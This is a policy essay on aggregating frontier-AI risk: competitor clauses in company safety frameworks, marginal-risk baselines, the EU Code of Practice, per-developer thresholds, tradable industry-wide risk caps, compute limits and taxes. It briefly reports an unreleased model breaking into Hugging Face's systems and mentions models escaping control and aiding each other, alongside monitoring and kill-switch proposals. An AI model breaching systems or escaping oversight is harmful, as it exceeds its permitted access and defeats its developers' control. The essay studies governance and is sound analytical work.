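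In their Centre for the Governance of AI brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure because it is easier to estimate than absolute risk, but they object to using competitors as the baseline. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because another airline had killed more people. European transport regulation compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires the new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. The closest parallel they find is in biology, where one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may seem to add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict oversight that AI companies don't have.

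The choice of baseline matters more with each new model. Suppose three developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts a model if it adds no more than 0.2 percentage points of yearly hazard to the developer's baseline. These figures are invented.

| Release | Model's hazard | Above the previous model | Above a world without AI | Summed hazard if all models stay in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
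| First | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Fifth | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Sixth | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

Every model passes when the developer compares it with the previous one, but only the first would pass if compared with a world without AI. If the models' dangers add up, the total hazard reaches 4.2 points. They might not, since people planning an attack could all choose the most dangerous model, but even then the hazard would be 1.2 points, six times the limit. A single developer could also get from 0.2 to 1.2 points by releasing a series of small upgrades instead of one large one.

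Alaga and Chen (2025) warn of this outcome in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. They call the two baselines "pre-AI" and "post-AI," and find that developers don't consistently say which one they use. They recommend that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. That would require someone to track the combined risk, which isn't any one company's job.

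A model's marginal risk also shrinks as the risk from other models grows. A model that adds a hazard of 0.1 creates a total risk of 9.5% if it is the only dangerous model. If other models have already brought the summed hazard to 2, the same model raises total risk from 86.5% to 87.8%, which its developer could truthfully call a small increase. The increase is small because the model makes a difference only if none of the others would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

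### What six companies wrote

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues find that at least six of them refer to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The table gives the versions they examined. (Open-weight models are ones that anybody can download.)

| Company | Version | Comparison with other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
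| OpenAI | April 2025 | Could adjust its safeguards if a rival's model has high or critical capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust its security if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
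| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

The practice spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024, and the other five companies introduced their comparisons between February and April 2025. Google DeepMind retreated a little in September 2025, when it removed a line saying that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

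Read literally, Meta's wording has an odd result: if two companies' models could each help a terrorist make the same weapon, neither would be critical, because the attack could happen with the other model. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. They compare the problem to a case in which a worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but courts in some places would still hold every owner liable.

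OpenAI sets stricter conditions than Anthropic. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It can then lower its own safeguards only if it judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

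The promise to stay more protective than the rival is useful because, if every company kept it, no company's safeguards could fall below those of the first careless one. But all the others could still fall almost to that level. Anthropic's 2025 clause did not include this promise. Instead, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI and to press the US government to reduce it.

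### Why match a careless rival?

Anthropic argued that if a rival had already passed a threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic would add little risk by lowering its own. OpenAI argued that its safeguards can achieve less when a rival is careless. Someone who can get help with an attack from one company's model loses little when another company refuses. None of the frameworks gives commercial disadvantage as a reason, but Williams and colleagues suspect it is one, since safeguards take time and money.

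Suppose three companies each receive 1,000 dangerous requests a year. Two of them block 99% of these requests and the third blocks 80%. If the people they turn away always get help from the third company, the stricter safeguards achieve nothing and the companies' argument is right. If those people give up instead, only 220 requests succeed in total, but that number rises to 580 if the two careful companies cut their blocking rate to 81%, which is still better than their rival's.

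OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the rival would allow this change, but its promise not to increase overall risk would forbid it only if OpenAI knew that the people it turned away were giving up.

### Three things a company would have to know

A company that wants to use such a clause must first establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough to trigger it. This is hard to establish even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied a higher level of protection without determining whether the model needed it. A company knows less about a rival's model, and the rival's announcements may be incomplete or exaggerated. Developers have sometimes tested one another's models, which helps.

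The company also has to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and testing a model from outside may not reveal them all. Two companies may use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of judging even their own safeguards.

Errors in these first two judgements can easily favour relaxing safeguards. A company that overestimates its rival's model, or underestimates its rival's safeguards, will conclude that it can lower its own, which would also save it money. The public can't easily check for this bias because the frameworks don't explain how the companies make the judgements.

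Finally, the company has to show that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise total risk, without any agreed definition of "meaningfully." For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list conditions that would have to hold:

- Attackers know that the rival's dangerous model exists. They may not, and might instead use a better-known model that has just become easier to abuse.
- Attackers can switch to it easily. Downloading and running an open-weight model can take more skill than using a chatbot.
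- Attackers gain nothing by using two models together. The brief considers this unlikely, because models with different strengths can be more dangerous in combination.

The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people using it, whatever another company's chatbot does. For loss of control, two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping could be nearly twice as dangerous as one, and escaped models might also help each other. The companies' argument therefore works best for a determined attacker who knows the market well, and badly for dangers that come from the models themselves.

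Even a company that got each of the three judgements right 80% of the time would get all three right only about half the time, if its mistakes were independent.

### No stated limit to compare with

Companies could guard against gradual drift by stating in advance how much risk they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any condition that an outsider could measure.

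Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores reflect what companies have put in writing, which may differ from what they do. This matters less here, because outsiders can't use an undisclosed risk tolerance to notice when a company's standards slip. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could let companies weaken their standards collectively.

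A competitor clause may also weaken legal enforcement. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company that lowered its safeguards under such a clause could say it was following its framework.

Comparison with peers can raise or lower a company's standards, depending on whether it compares itself with its best peers or its worst. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

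### How the rules changed in 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can be careful without being overtaken only when it is well ahead. If other companies copied the rule, most would be free to continue without adequate safeguards, because at most one company can have a significant lead at any time. If the race were close, nobody would have to pause. A pause also lets rivals catch up, so a leader that paused for long enough could lose the lead that had required it to pause.

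OpenAI began revising its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks. The company said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

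As a precaution, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which increased the computing power they need by roughly 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

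In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, and OpenAI said it therefore needed stronger safeguards. The announcement linked to the April 2025 framework, so the competitor clause was presumably still in force. That clause applies when a rival reaches the critical level first, but OpenAI was responding to its own model, so the episode provides little evidence of how OpenAI would use the clause.

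OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the finished rewrite by the end of November. That month it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains and monitors its models from research to release. In another November proposal, described in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI called for shared capability thresholds that no developer would cross without showing adequate safeguards, partly to keep cautious companies from being at a commercial disadvantage. The competitor clause addresses the same worry by letting OpenAI do less, whereas this proposal asks more of its rivals.

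### What the EU's code allows

The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most advanced models assess and reduce large-scale risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, requires a company to define the level of risk it considers acceptable, justify that level, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable with a margin for error. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each company chooses its own acceptable level, and the test covers the risks from one model, not the total from all companies' models.

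The code does allow some comparison. A company has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. It doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its safety report. It can also skip independent testing before release, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes. But it must still find the new model's own risks acceptable.

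A company can't simply choose a careless rival's product as its reference. The reference model must normally have passed the full risk assessment, with a report sent to the EU's AI Office. The company must also know enough about the model to carry out that assessment itself, which includes having access to its parameters, the numbers that define a trained model. Under the code, a company is presumed to have this knowledge of its own models, but it would rarely have it of a rival's unless the rival published a great deal.

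*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, adds that companies judge whether two models are similarly safe partly by comparing their benchmark scores. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains that the provision is meant to reduce the work required for smaller models. If Anthropic trained Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and showed that Opus, the largest, was safe, it would have much less to do for the other two.

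The code is weaker on two points. A model that was already on sale when the Commission published the chapter can qualify as a reference without the full assessment. The code also exempts a model from its cybersecurity requirements if at least one open-weight model is more capable. This makes some sense, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one that is free to download. But each more capable open-weight release exempts more models, whether or not anyone has shown that the new level of capability is safe. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may use competitors as a baseline for risks other than theft and unauthorised access.

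Other parts of the code raise standards. Companies must use testing methods that are at least state of the art, so when one developer invents a better test, the others may have to adopt it.

### What carries over to a levy

A relative levy and a competitor clause give developers different incentives when a rival becomes careless. Suppose developer X, in the earlier example, lets its risk rate rise from 1.0 to 1.6 percent. Under a competitor clause, Y might now be able to relax its own safeguards. Under the rate levy, Y would start receiving $2 billion because the mean has risen. But it would still lose $1.33 billion by letting its own rate rise from 0.8 to 1.0 percent, the same amount as before X's lapse, so it would have no extra reason to copy X.

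A prize based on safety rank is closer to a competitor clause. As in the earlier contest, a developer that is already well ahead on safety has less reason to improve, and it can gain that lead simply because a rival's safety lapses.

Comparing models is difficult under all of these schemes too. A government could at least require every developer to hand over the same information and, unlike a developer, it wouldn't save money on safeguards by finding a rival dangerous. Developers would still want to look safe, though. A benchmark based on peers can also drift with them, as it did in the series of six models.

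The companies' argument about switching raises another problem for a levy. If attackers always use whichever model is easiest to abuse, and that model is X's, better safeguards at Z won't prevent any attacks. Only X's improvements would help, and only until another model became the easiest to abuse. Yet the rate levy would reward the same reduction in measured risk equally at all three developers.

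## Can a fixed limit be set for each developer, and for all together?

A fixed limit wouldn't loosen when competitors become careless. A government could set one for each developer (a threshold) or one for all developers together (a cap). Companies and researchers have worked on thresholds for several years, while a cap on total risk is still little more than an idea.

### From a level of risk to a level of capability

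Some dangerous industries already work to numerical limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would stop a plane from flying and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses similar *risk thresholds* for AI, which would limit how likely a given harm may become.

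AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds* instead. These are abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that would call for stronger safeguards if a model had them. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but a capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk it allows.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a limit on risk to set a limit on capability. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then trace how a model could lead to harm, work out the level of capability at which the risk would pass the limit, and choose safeguards that bring the risk back down.

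Suppose that 50 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. If a government will accept an extra 0.1% chance of a successful attack each year, each group's chance can rise to at most three in 100,000, so the capability threshold is the point at which a model triples an attacker's chance of success. But if 500 groups are trying, the same threshold allows an extra risk of 1%, ten times what the government will accept.

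Because such estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. They still see advantages in setting a number, because a company that has named its limit in advance will find it harder to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk is acceptable. But the company also gains a reason to produce low estimates. Raman, Madkour and colleagues suggest a margin of safety in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If estimates might be ten times too low, a government that would accept a 1% risk should set the limit at 0.1%.

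### One threshold for every company

If each company chooses its own thresholds, a company with weak ones puts pressure on the others. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues try to derive common minimum thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that automates AI research, and they get a different kind of answer for each.

For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the damage it does, then compare the results with and without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, though the true figure could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their assumptions, giving the public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of expected harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut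 attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access gives them.

The researchers acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own guesses. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, and the calculation leaves out AI that helps defenders. They therefore base their threshold on a test in which an AI agent attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps, rather than on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole attack using no more than 100 million tokens.

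No model had done this before 2026. GPT-5.5 then completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.5 because of its framework, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold. A common threshold would have applied to both models. To guard against a lucky result, Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the interval they chose, a single success meets this requirement, so it adds less caution than it seems to.

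The researchers could not derive a usable threshold for biological weapons. They can say what evidence one would need, but that evidence doesn't exist yet. An attack has several stages, from choosing an agent to spreading it, and AI has so far helped most with the stages that depend on information. No existing test combines coverage of every stage, independent support and room for models to improve. There is also almost no record of sophisticated modern attacks to check an estimate against.

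For automated AI research, they measure the pace of progress instead of harm. A company would cross the threshold if a model made progress at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models gained about 16 points a year in the baseline period and about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the trend, between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored 161 and would have needed about 175 to cross the threshold.

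Anterola and colleagues use the trend from a fixed past period, because steady acceleration would raise a moving trend and might never exceed it. A benchmark based on peers has the same weakness as a moving trend. But Anterola and colleagues' limit is generous, since a company could make four years' progress every year, indefinitely, without reaching it.

A threshold also needs someone who can enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two company proposals from the summer of 2026. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground a plane. It accompanied the essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's proposal would not let the evaluator block a release.

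### Why thresholds don't limit the total

Even a perfectly enforced threshold applies to each developer separately. The table shows the total risk if every developer stays exactly at a threshold of 1% a year and their risks are independent.

| Number of developers | Total risk in one year | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 63% |

With ten developers, a catastrophe within ten years is more likely than not, even though no developer has broken a rule. The total would be lower if the same events tended to cause failures at several developers. If all ten would fail in exactly the same circumstances, total risk would be only 1% a year. But different companies' models may fail for different reasons, so a government can't count on that much overlap.

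A threshold for each model is even looser, because a developer with five models in use gets five allowances. A developer could also get a second allowance by splitting into two companies.

Aviation's limit works in a similar way. If planes fly twice as many hours at the same failure rate, the expected number of failures doubles. People accept this partly because everyone else can learn from even a terrible crash and keep flying, whereas the worst AI catastrophes might leave nobody to learn from them.

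Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, make the general point that companies manage their own risks while society accepts the combined risk. The researchers consider it hard to determine how large the combined risk is, or which systems contribute to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the build-up of risk across the industry as an unsolved problem.

A government could respond by tightening the threshold whenever a developer joined. To hold total risk at 1% a year, it would have to limit each of ten developers to about 0.1%. An existing developer would face a stricter limit because of a newcomer, and a developer with millions of customers would have the same limit as one with a few hundred.

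### A budget for the whole industry

Under a cap, a government would first set the total and then divide it among developers. Suppose it decides that developers X, Y and Z may together add no more than 1.2 percentage points of hazard a year. They currently add 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 points, or 2.4 in total. The government issues twelve shares, each permitting 0.1 points, and gives four to each developer. A developer that doesn't hold enough shares must lower its risk rate, do less or buy shares from somebody else.

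Trading would let the developers that can reduce hazard most cheaply make more of the reductions. If removing 0.1 points costs X $0.3 billion and Z $2 billion, Z might buy two of X's shares for $1 billion each. Z would then spend $2 billion instead of the $4 billion it would need to remove 0.2 points itself. X would receive $2 billion and spend an extra $0.6 billion on safety. The summed hazard would still be 1.2 points.

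The cap would also hold if the industry grew. In the earlier example, all three developers halved their risk rates and quadrupled their activity, which doubled the summed hazard to 4.8 points. At their new risk rates, this cap would limit them to about three units of activity in total, instead of twelve.

A cap has another advantage when developers are racing. In the extension of Gan's model that adds a contribution levy, the levy had to reach 48 times a developer's stake to match a common rule on pace. A government with a cap wouldn't need to know the stake. Developers that badly wanted to win would bid up the price of shares, but the number of shares would stay fixed.

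However, one developer's safety work might no longer lower total risk. If Z made its models safer, it could sell its spare shares to X, and X could use them for riskier work. Total risk would fall only if the government cancelled some shares.

In a market with only three or four buyers, a rich developer might also buy more shares than it needs to stop a rival from training its next model. This would keep hazard down but could leave one company with most of the power. The government could limit how many shares each company may hold, though that would also prevent some useful trades.

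Risk still adds up under a yearly budget. A total risk of 1% a year becomes about 39% over 50 years. If the danger comes mainly from a transition to much more powerful AI, the government might prefer a single budget for the whole transition, say 5%, which developers could use slowly or quickly. They would then have to save some of it for later systems, which are probably more dangerous, without being sure how much they would need.

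There seems to be little work on tradable shares of catastrophic risk. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use the term "risk budget" for limits on the risk from a single system's data, hardware and algorithms. Setting an industry-wide budget would require adding up such figures across companies that estimate them differently.

### Limiting computing power instead

Most proposals for international limits restrict computing power because it is easier to measure than hazard. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a global limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a treaty that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips to check compliance, and prohibit research that would help create superintelligence or make cheating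 easier.

A limit on the size of a training run is a threshold, even if it applies worldwide. Ten developers can each train several models just below it. A true cap would limit the total computing power that all developers use. That would restrain activity more directly, but developers might use their allowance for the most dangerous purposes if these were also the most profitable.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three reasons why training compute is a poor guide to danger. Models for different purposes, such as language and images, need very different amounts of compute. Better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same amount, so limits soon go out of date. Training compute also doesn't measure how widely people use a model. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to find models that deserve closer examination.

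Better algorithms could quickly undo a cap on computing power. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years developers with the same computing power could train as if they had 27 times as much. The government would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year to offset these gains. It would have to guess the right reduction, because companies don't publish all their improvements.

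A more elaborate stand-in could combine compute with other measures. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a measure modelled on the way bank regulators weight assets by risk:

compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A measures how autonomously the model can act, and R measures how widely it reaches into other systems, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score addresses one of the complaints in the California report, because a model that nobody uses scores much lower than one that runs inside thousands of companies.

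But the scales for A and R are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems at the time. If a new system is twice as autonomous as the old leader, the old leader's score falls by half even though that system hasn't changed. If every system becomes twice as autonomous, no score changes. The paper presents this as an advantage, and it may be one for deciding which models need the strongest safeguards, but a cap on the sum of these scores would miss any growth in autonomy or reach that the whole industry shared. A government that wanted its cap to limit that growth would have to set a fixed top for each scale.

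### Limiting the pace of research

A government could instead limit how fast AI improves. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the United States and China together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this course but does not predict it.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the plan's four principles. The agreement would ban the sudden leaps in capability that might come from AI automating AI research. It would require the data centres that train the most advanced models to publish what they are doing, including their training methods. It would let several companies in several countries reach similar capability. And it would make progress reversible, for instance by fitting new computing equipment with kill switches that the rival country controls.

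The plan favors having more companies, even though total risk under per-developer thresholds grows with the number of developers. Much of the danger from extra developers comes from racing, which a slowdown that every country can verify would weaken. More companies would also make it harder for one of them to seize power. Some conflict remains, because each company would still be one more place where a model could escape.

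The Fortune article *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) covers a more modest proposal, a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Its signatories, who include senior executives, ask the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this becomes necessary. They want it to be possible to impose a limit, but they don't yet ask for a particular one.

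Limiting the pace of progress gives safety researchers more time, but it doesn't stop a company from using its existing models more recklessly or selling them to more people. Outsiders can also measure pace only from models they know about, so a company could delay a release to make its progress look slower. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies disclose how far they have automated AI research, since they can currently keep most of this information private.

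*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes tying regulation more directly to risk. An outside body or government agency would build AI forecasters that could read, but not change, each leading company's code, training runs and research notes. Each forecaster would independently estimate the chance of events such as a biological disaster over the next one to twelve months. A high enough estimate would trigger regulation before anyone had shown that a model was dangerous.

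A government could, in principle, add up these forecasts across companies and compare the total with a cap. It is much less clear whether the forecasts would be accurate. An AI forecaster could show its skill on common events, such as whether a model will pass a test next month, but this would be little evidence of how well it predicts disasters that have never happened.

### Is a limit better than a price?

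A cap fixes the amount of hazard and lets its price vary, while a tax does the opposite. A government could get the same result with either if it knew exactly what it would cost developers to reduce hazard, but it doesn't. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which instrument leads to costlier mistakes when the government lacks this knowledge.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) restate his condition in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Applied to AI risk, a limit is better than a price when marginal damage (the harm from a little more hazard) is steeper than marginal cost (what developers give up to have a little less). When marginal cost is nearly flat, a small mistake in the price causes a large change in the amount of hazard.

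For example, a government expects that once hazard reaches one percentage point, a small increase would do harm at a rate of $10 billion a point and benefit developers at the same rate. It can cap hazard at one point or tax it at $10 billion a point. Developers then turn out to value extra hazard at $15 billion a point when hazard is at one point, and this value falls by $5 billion with each point they add. They therefore go up to two points under the tax but stay at one under the cap.

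The table shows which outcome is better, depending on how steeply marginal damage rises. Each loss is how far society falls short of the best possible result.

| Rise in marginal damage with each extra point | Best amount of hazard | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 points | $0 | $2.5bn |
| $5bn | 1.5 points | $1.25bn | $1.25bn |
| $20bn | 1.2 points | $8bn | $0.5bn |

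With straight lines like these, the loss under the tax is (b ÷ c)² times the loss under the cap, where b is the slope of marginal damage and c is the slope of marginal cost. The tax and the cap are equally good when the slopes are equal, as in the middle row.

The formula for total risk suggests that a tax is better than a cap, even for a severe catastrophe, because marginal damage falls as hazard rises. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the first point of hazard adds about $10 billion in expected damage. When the summed hazard is already 1, another point adds only about $3.7 billion, because a catastrophe is already likely. A larger catastrophe would justify a higher tax, but marginal damage would still fall as hazard rose.

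Ignorance about the size or probability of a catastrophe also doesn't by itself favour a limit over a price. If developers don't respond to facts that nobody knows, ignorance of those facts causes the same error under either policy.

There are better reasons to prefer a limit. A government would probably have to regulate computing power or capability instead of hazard itself, and hazard might rise very steeply with capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, a catastrophe can happen only once the leading firm has passed a safety threshold. Near such a threshold, setting a tax on capability slightly too low could lead to enormous harm.

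Racing also makes developers sensitive to mistakes in setting the tax. In the extension of Gan's model, a contribution levy of 15 times the stake kept total risk at 12%, but one of 3 times the stake let it rise to 33%. A government that can't tell whether risk is 1% or 10% could easily set the levy wrong by a factor of five.

Finally, the events that make AI more profitable may also make it more dangerous. If a breakthrough let models work for weeks without supervision, developers would gain more from using them. Under a tax set before the breakthrough, they would expand just as the danger increased. A cap would limit their expansion, provided that the government measured their hazard correctly or had capped the computing power they needed.

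The case for a limit seems fairly strong if a government has to regulate computing power or the pace of development. It is weaker if the government can measure hazard directly, although a cap on risk would also be easiest to run in that case.

### When developers don't share the regulator's fears

Guerreiro and colleagues find a different problem with taxes. Developers may believe their systems are safer than the regulator thinks, and the regulator can't observe those beliefs.

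If the government charges for harm only after it happens, an optimistic developer will expect to pay too little. A developer that sees a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm expects to pay $1 billion. A regulator that sees a 1% chance would want the developer to expect to pay $10 billion. The regulator could multiply the charge by ten, but it would need to know the developer's estimate to choose that multiplier. If the developer thought the chance was 0.5%, the tenfold charge would make it expect to pay $50 billion, and it might abandon a useful product.

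An advance tax based on the regulator's estimate avoids this difficulty when the developer is deciding whether to release its system fully. But in the model, the developer can first release the system to a small group to learn about the risks. It may test on too many people, apparently because it expects the results to reassure the regulator and reduce the later tax.

They therefore propose approval in two stages. The regulator would either approve a system at once or require a test of a certain size, then use the test results to decide whether to permit a full release or withdraw the system. In the model, this achieves the best outcome for society. Britain's financial regulator has used a similar approach since 2015 to let firms try new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 other regulators have copied it.

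The model has only one developer, so it does not cover a race between developers or their total risk. A regulator that approved ten systems one by one, each with an acceptable risk, could still end up with too much risk overall. The model also assumes that withdrawing a system ends its harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that spreads false information, but not for a system that has copied itself elsewhere or that thousands of people have downloaded.

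### Limits based on numbers nobody can check

The most obvious objection to a cap on total risk is that nobody can measure total risk. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and combine the probability of each step. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that this method works badly for general-purpose AI because people use it in too many ways for anyone to list every failure in advance. The EU's code calls for companies to use state-of-the-art methods for modelling risk, but experts don't agree on what those are.

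Even choosing the level of a cap depends on disputed forecasts. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI advances rapidly by 2030. The institute defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Spread evenly over about 75 years, that is roughly 0.14% a year. A cap of 1% a year would allow about seven times the risk the median expert already expects. It would also slightly exceed the annual risk implied by a 50% forecast, so neither forecaster would regard it as much of a safeguard.

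Assessment errors also directly affect the total. If assessors underestimate everyone's hazard by a factor of ten, a cap of 1% allows a real risk of about 10%. Trading can make this worse. Suppose assessors estimate Z's contribution to the risk at 0.3 points when it is really 0.6. Z can profit from the error by selling shares for the uncounted 0.3 points to X, which uses them for more risky work. The real total then exceeds the cap, even though the official total stays within it.

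A government that wants to limit total risk has to accept rough estimates or count something else. Raman and colleagues favour thresholds that are "good, not perfect" over waiting for better data. That seems sensible for deciding when a developer needs stronger safeguards, but it is harder to defend for tradable shares of the total, because billions of dollars could depend on small differences between estimates.

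### Developers outside the limit

A national cap doesn't bind foreign developers, and a domestic developer could move its training abroad. Suppose the United States holds X, Y and Z to 1.2 points in total, while a foreign developer adds 1.0 point. If the foreign developer takes some of their customers and grows by half, the summed hazard becomes 2.7 points. This is less than the 3.4 points that all four would have added without the cap, but the foreign developer's growth cancels 0.5 points of the reduction. The loss could be larger if the foreign developer is less careful or if American developers are the only ones likely to share their safety research.

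A national levy has the same problem, though a levy that returns its revenue leaves domestic developers with more money to compete. A cap doesn't have to take money from the industry either, because the government can give the shares away.

An international agreement would need ways to catch cheating. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they admit that new methods of building AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project recognises similar obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tension with China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the project's plan, thinks it is still worth recommending what would actually be good. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have already criticised the plan because they reject its fear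 of superintelligence.

Checking compliance could help some people cheat. Kokotajlo wants companies to be transparent about everything except their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. This would let outsiders inspect the companies' safety work, but it would also reveal their methods to anyone secretly building a competing system. That risk might be worth taking if the agreement made large secret training runs difficult, which is why proposals of this kind rely heavily on keeping track of chips.

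### Who gets the shares?

Even if every country agreed on the total, developers would fight over how to divide it. Here are three ways to divide the cap of 1.2 points among X, Y and Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current contribution | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Equal shares | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shares in proportion to current contribution | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Auction | buys what it needs | buys what it needs | buys what it needs |

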